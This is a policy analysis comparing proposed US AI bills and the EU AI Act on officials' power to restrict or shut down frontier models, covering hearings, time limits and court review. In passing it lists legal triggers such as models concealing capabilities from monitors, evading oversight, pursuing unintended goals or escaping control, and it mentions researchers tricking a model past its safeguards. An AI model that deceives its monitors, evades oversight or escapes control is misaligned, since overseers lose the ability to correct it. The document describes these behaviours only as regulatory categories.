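An official who can block a release can attach conditions to the approval and change them later. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, describes how a developer might at first have to show that its model won't help anyone build a cyberweapon, and some administrations later have to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to generative AI in 2023. Regulators there came to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model fitted "core socialist values".

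China's experience shows what officials can do with an approval requirement. It is weaker evidence of what American officials would do, since China's censors already had great power before the registry existed and no independent court constrained them. The Cato Institute instead uses an American comparison, arguing that the FDA can order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons and that an AI regulator would probably punish disfavoured companies in the same way. The long fight over Plan B gives this argument some support. Cato considers the risk especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content.

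In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that government approval would make anyone safer. He argues that a regulator can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model faces a nearly infinite range of inputs and surprises even its developer. A government certificate might therefore create false confidence, and the cost of getting one would fall hardest on start-ups. He would rely on lawsuits after harm occurs and on companies' own caution, noting that Anthropic held back Mythos without being ordered to.

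This is a strong argument against certifying models as safe. But an emergency power requires only a finding that a model is dangerous, which testers can make even if they can't prove that a model is safe. Lawsuits also work badly for harms too large for any company to pay for. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos is evidence that companies can police themselves, but a law also has to deal with the least careful developer.

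The bigger problem is that existing laws still apply if Congress refuses to pass a new one. Lyons and Loesel both wrote in early May, and Loesel recommended voluntary testing partly because it needed no new legal authority. Five weeks later, Lutnick shut down two models with an export-control letter. To deny the executive this power, Congress would have to repeal or restrict parts of existing statutes, which neither Lyons nor Loesel proposed.

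After the June shutdown, Cato concluded that the improvised system was in some ways worse than formal licensing, because its decisions were almost impossible to trace or dispute. It still opposed FDA-style approval, but it urged Congress to create a process with clear limits. The Center for American Progress, on the left, reached a similar view. It accepts that the administration's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but thinks its record of retaliation leaves little reason to trust the administration with an unlimited power.

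A new statute can also make matters worse. If it gives officials a limited power but leaves their older, unlimited powers in place, they can use whichever suits them. The most important question about each bill is therefore whether its limits would also apply to the older powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

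In June, officials would have had to explain how a bypass that produced one exploit demonstration created a danger on that scale. They might have pointed to the stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's main defence was that rival models could do the same things. The definition excludes information that people can already find from a source "other than a foundation model", so a comparison with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would not have met that exclusion. Anthropic could have raised the comparison over help with a weapon, which counts only if it is "not publicly available".

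The Secretary would start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, he would have to give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days and would have to describe the risk, any repair that would remove it, and the criteria for lifting the restriction. The developer would have ten days to request a further hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At that hearing he would carry the burden of proof and have to hand over "all information" he had relied on. The bill makes no exception for classified evidence, which favors the company, and the intelligence agencies would probably ask Congress to add one.

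A final order could follow, lasting 90 days and renewable any number of times, with a new finding each time. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington and argue that the order was arbitrary and capricious, for example because a rival's equally capable model was still on sale. The export statute gives developers no such right.

During the provisional stage, though, the company would have less access to a court than it has now. No judge could review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority under the bill was unconstitutional. A company that said the Secretary was punishing it for its views would be challenging a particular order rather than the law, so it might have to wait for a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, which is longer than the entire Fable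 5 shutdown, a court might never review it.

A judge might hear constitutional claims despite this, because *Webster v. Doe* (1988) requires Congress to say very clearly that it is barring such claims before courts will conclude that it has. But it would be simpler for Congress to let a judge hear retaliation claims from the first day.

The publication requirements have a similar gap. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and his reasons for withdrawing an order, and explain any redactions. He would not have to publish a provisional order, but four congressional committees would get a copy within three days.

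Some other clauses would leave officials more room than they first appear to:

- The Secretary must attach a technical assessment to his finding if he has published methods for making one. Nothing in the bill requires him to publish any, so a secretary who kept his methods secret could skip the assessment.
- An order would automatically cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. One finding could therefore delay a company's next release as well.
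- The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but never lower it. This would stop an official from moving the line to catch a small company that had criticised him, but he could still raise it to free a friend, after public comment and a delay of at least 180 days.

One clause would make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the executive branch, including the President, may limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would help a disfavoured company most, because the company could sue over any such restriction imposed another way. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong commentary, suggests that Congress may be trying to take back some control from the executive.

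But the clause applies only to restrictions based on catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. A later secretary could cite the same risk without mentioning a catastrophe, and use the export statute with no expiry date or ordinary court review. Companies would then get the most protection when officials alleged the greatest danger, so an official could avoid the safeguards by alleging a smaller one. A judge might apply the clause despite the official's stated reason, since it also covers restrictions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. Extending the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do would be safer.

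The clause applies to any action whose purpose is to limit a release, so it might even cover a request like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. That would probably change little, because developers would still have good reasons not to sue over a request.

The bill does less to prevent favouritism. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that only the auditors of roughly five companies would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and that he would not have to act. He could ignore a referral about a friend's model without telling Congress. But state attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals would know about it, and some would belong to the other party.

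### The draft it came from

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The draft gives no official the power to halt a model. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could sue a developer that broke the draft's rules on transparency and audits, and a judge could order the developer to comply. Such an order could delay a model, but officials would first have to persuade the court, and the developer could appeal.

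Of the designs in the four bills, this one would be the hardest to misuse against a company, but also among the slowest in an emergency. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to seven days just to report it to the Attorney General. The bill's main provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The FRONTIER Act omits some of the draft's best protections. The draft would have established CAISI by statute with $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, and barred governments from regulating developers on the basis of information the developers had given CAISI. It would also have ordered a study of "jawboning", official pressure on AI companies over lawful expression. The study was to consider record-keeping rules for officials who contact these companies, which might help expose phone calls that leave no public trace. It might still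 not have covered a request to delay a release for security reasons, because the definition of jawboning concerns expression.

A loosely worded clause in the draft would have let CAISI's director revoke an auditor's licence based on "any other findings" that the auditor was unable to do the job. The FRONTIER Act drops that phrase, but its list of grounds for revocation is not exhaustive, and the Under Secretary could add others by regulation.

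### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA, order a proportionate response to a "covered incident", up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that such an incident had occurred. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

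Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill requires an incident to have already occurred, but it defines some incidents very broadly. They include a model concealing a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system, and a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. AI agents do unintended things fairly often, so an official could probably find a covered incident at most large developers and choose which incident to act on.

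Each year, the Secretary would also redefine by rule which companies and systems the law covers, and could consider any factor he found relevant. The bill initially covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A secretary could change those figures to reach one company or spare another, though he would have to do so in public, which is some protection.

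An order under this bill would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would not have to lift it once the company had fixed the fault. The company would get no hearing beforehand. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if he did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require him to publish the order. The company would have to notify its users as far as practicable.

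The bill would add a power without limiting any of the existing ones. It would not have authorised the June shutdown, because Amazon's researchers had tricked Fable 5 into helping them and the model had not pursued a goal of its own. It also would not have stopped Lutnick from using export controls.

The bill might also not cover the incident that prompted it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others.

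### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's own bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would not explicitly give any official the power to restrict a model. The Commerce Secretary would decide by regulation which developers and models it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report events such as a stolen model, an attempt by a model to evade oversight, or the discovery of dangerous hacking abilities. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented an incident.

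The bill bars federal, state and local governments from using a developer's reports to regulate it or take enforcement action against it. But it also permits any use to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety, and an export-control letter easily fits that exception. A company could report a flaw as the law required and lose its model the next day, without the protection it was relying on. Congress could fix this by letting officials use a report to issue a temporary order but not to punish the company that filed it.

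A second clause would let the Secretary "require corrective action", but only to enforce the reporting rules, so it probably means making a company hand over missing records. An ambitious Secretary might still claim that the clause covers changes to a model. The Secretary could also add new kinds of reportable event by regulation.

Under the bill, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of both parties and the chairs of six committees about a report of imminent or continuing danger. The bill does not require the Secretary to inform the senior opposition members of those committees. The public could not obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, because the bill exempts them.

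### What the bills leave out, and their prospects

None of the four bills sets rules for the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, where developers now face the most pressure. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision. Such a provision would fit easily into the FRONTIER Act and would make it harder for officials to keep a company waiting without ever refusing it.

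All four proposals face a deadline. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again. In early December their positions were as follows:

- The FRONTIER Act had gone to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but not the full text.
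- The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.
- The Incident Reporting Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, the last step that LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) had recorded by July.
- The Great American Act remained a draft, and its main provisions on frontier models had moved into the FRONTIER Act.

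Obernolte hopes to pass his summer bill before the new Congress begins, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill the newspaper describes would give CAISI $100 million a year. That matches the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act, so it is unclear which text he means.

Public dispute about the FRONTIER Act has focused more on state laws than on emergency orders. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The revised version would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal one. This matters for favouritism because a state with its own rules could still act against a company that the federal government was protecting.

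Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress may be keener than this one to limit what Trump's officials can do to AI companies, but he can veto any bill. A law that binds this administration will therefore probably need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override him, which is about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat votes in favour.

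### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, which gives officials some discretion over which companies have the extra duties.

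The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The procedure runs through five articles of the Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a model's provider. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts for these evaluations and require access to the model, including its source code.

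The power that matters most to a company is in Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not repeat this condition for withdrawing a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". This is odd because withdrawal is the harsher measure, although EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately in any case. Article 93 sets no end date for restrictions.

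A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Anthropic's June settlement worked similarly, but the EU AI Act provides for such agreements, and the Commission records them in a formal decision.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU product-safety law gives other companies. Before taking a measure, the Commission must give the provider at least ten working days to respond. It must also state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

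Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also challenge a restriction before the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The restriction stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

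These rules would have given Anthropic much more than it got in June, including a written explanation. But the Commission investigates, tests and decides cases in the first instance, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The courts have not had time to test how the Commission uses those powers in a contested case.

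American politicians have long complained that Europe's digital rules single out American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations that he said were designed to harm American technology while sparing Chinese firms. The European Commission replied that Europe has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to companies of any nationality. It pointed to recent cases under the EU's online-safety law against AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all of which have Chinese owners or origins.

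Those cases are good evidence against the claim that Chinese firms escape scrutiny. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, which has a different threshold and is enforced by different officials. American companies build most of the largest models, so a neutral threshold will mostly apply to them, just as a rule about dangerous hacking abilities applied mostly to Anthropic at first. Gentler treatment of a European or Chinese developer whose model exceeded the same threshold and had the same fault would be a better sign of bias. Lyons makes a separate complaint about Europe, that heavy regulation delays products and discourages investment, which could be true even if the Commission treated every company alike.

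### The laws compared

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Great American Act draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restrict a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Nobody explicitly | A court | European Commission |
| Finding needed | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | None set | A breach of the draft's rules | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
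| Time limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | None set | Up to the court | None |
| Hearing first | Yes, unless too urgent | No | Only before a fine | Yes, in court | Yes, unless too urgent |
| Publication | Final orders, renewals and withdrawals | Company notifies users | None | Usually through court records | Not required for restrictions |
| Appeal | Commerce hearing; court after a final order | Reconsideration; D.C. Circuit | No special route | Ordinary appeals | General Court, then Court of Justice |
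| Older US powers | Displaced for catastrophic risk only | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Not applicable |
| Status | In committee, under revision | In committee | In committee when last recorded | Never introduced as a whole | In force |
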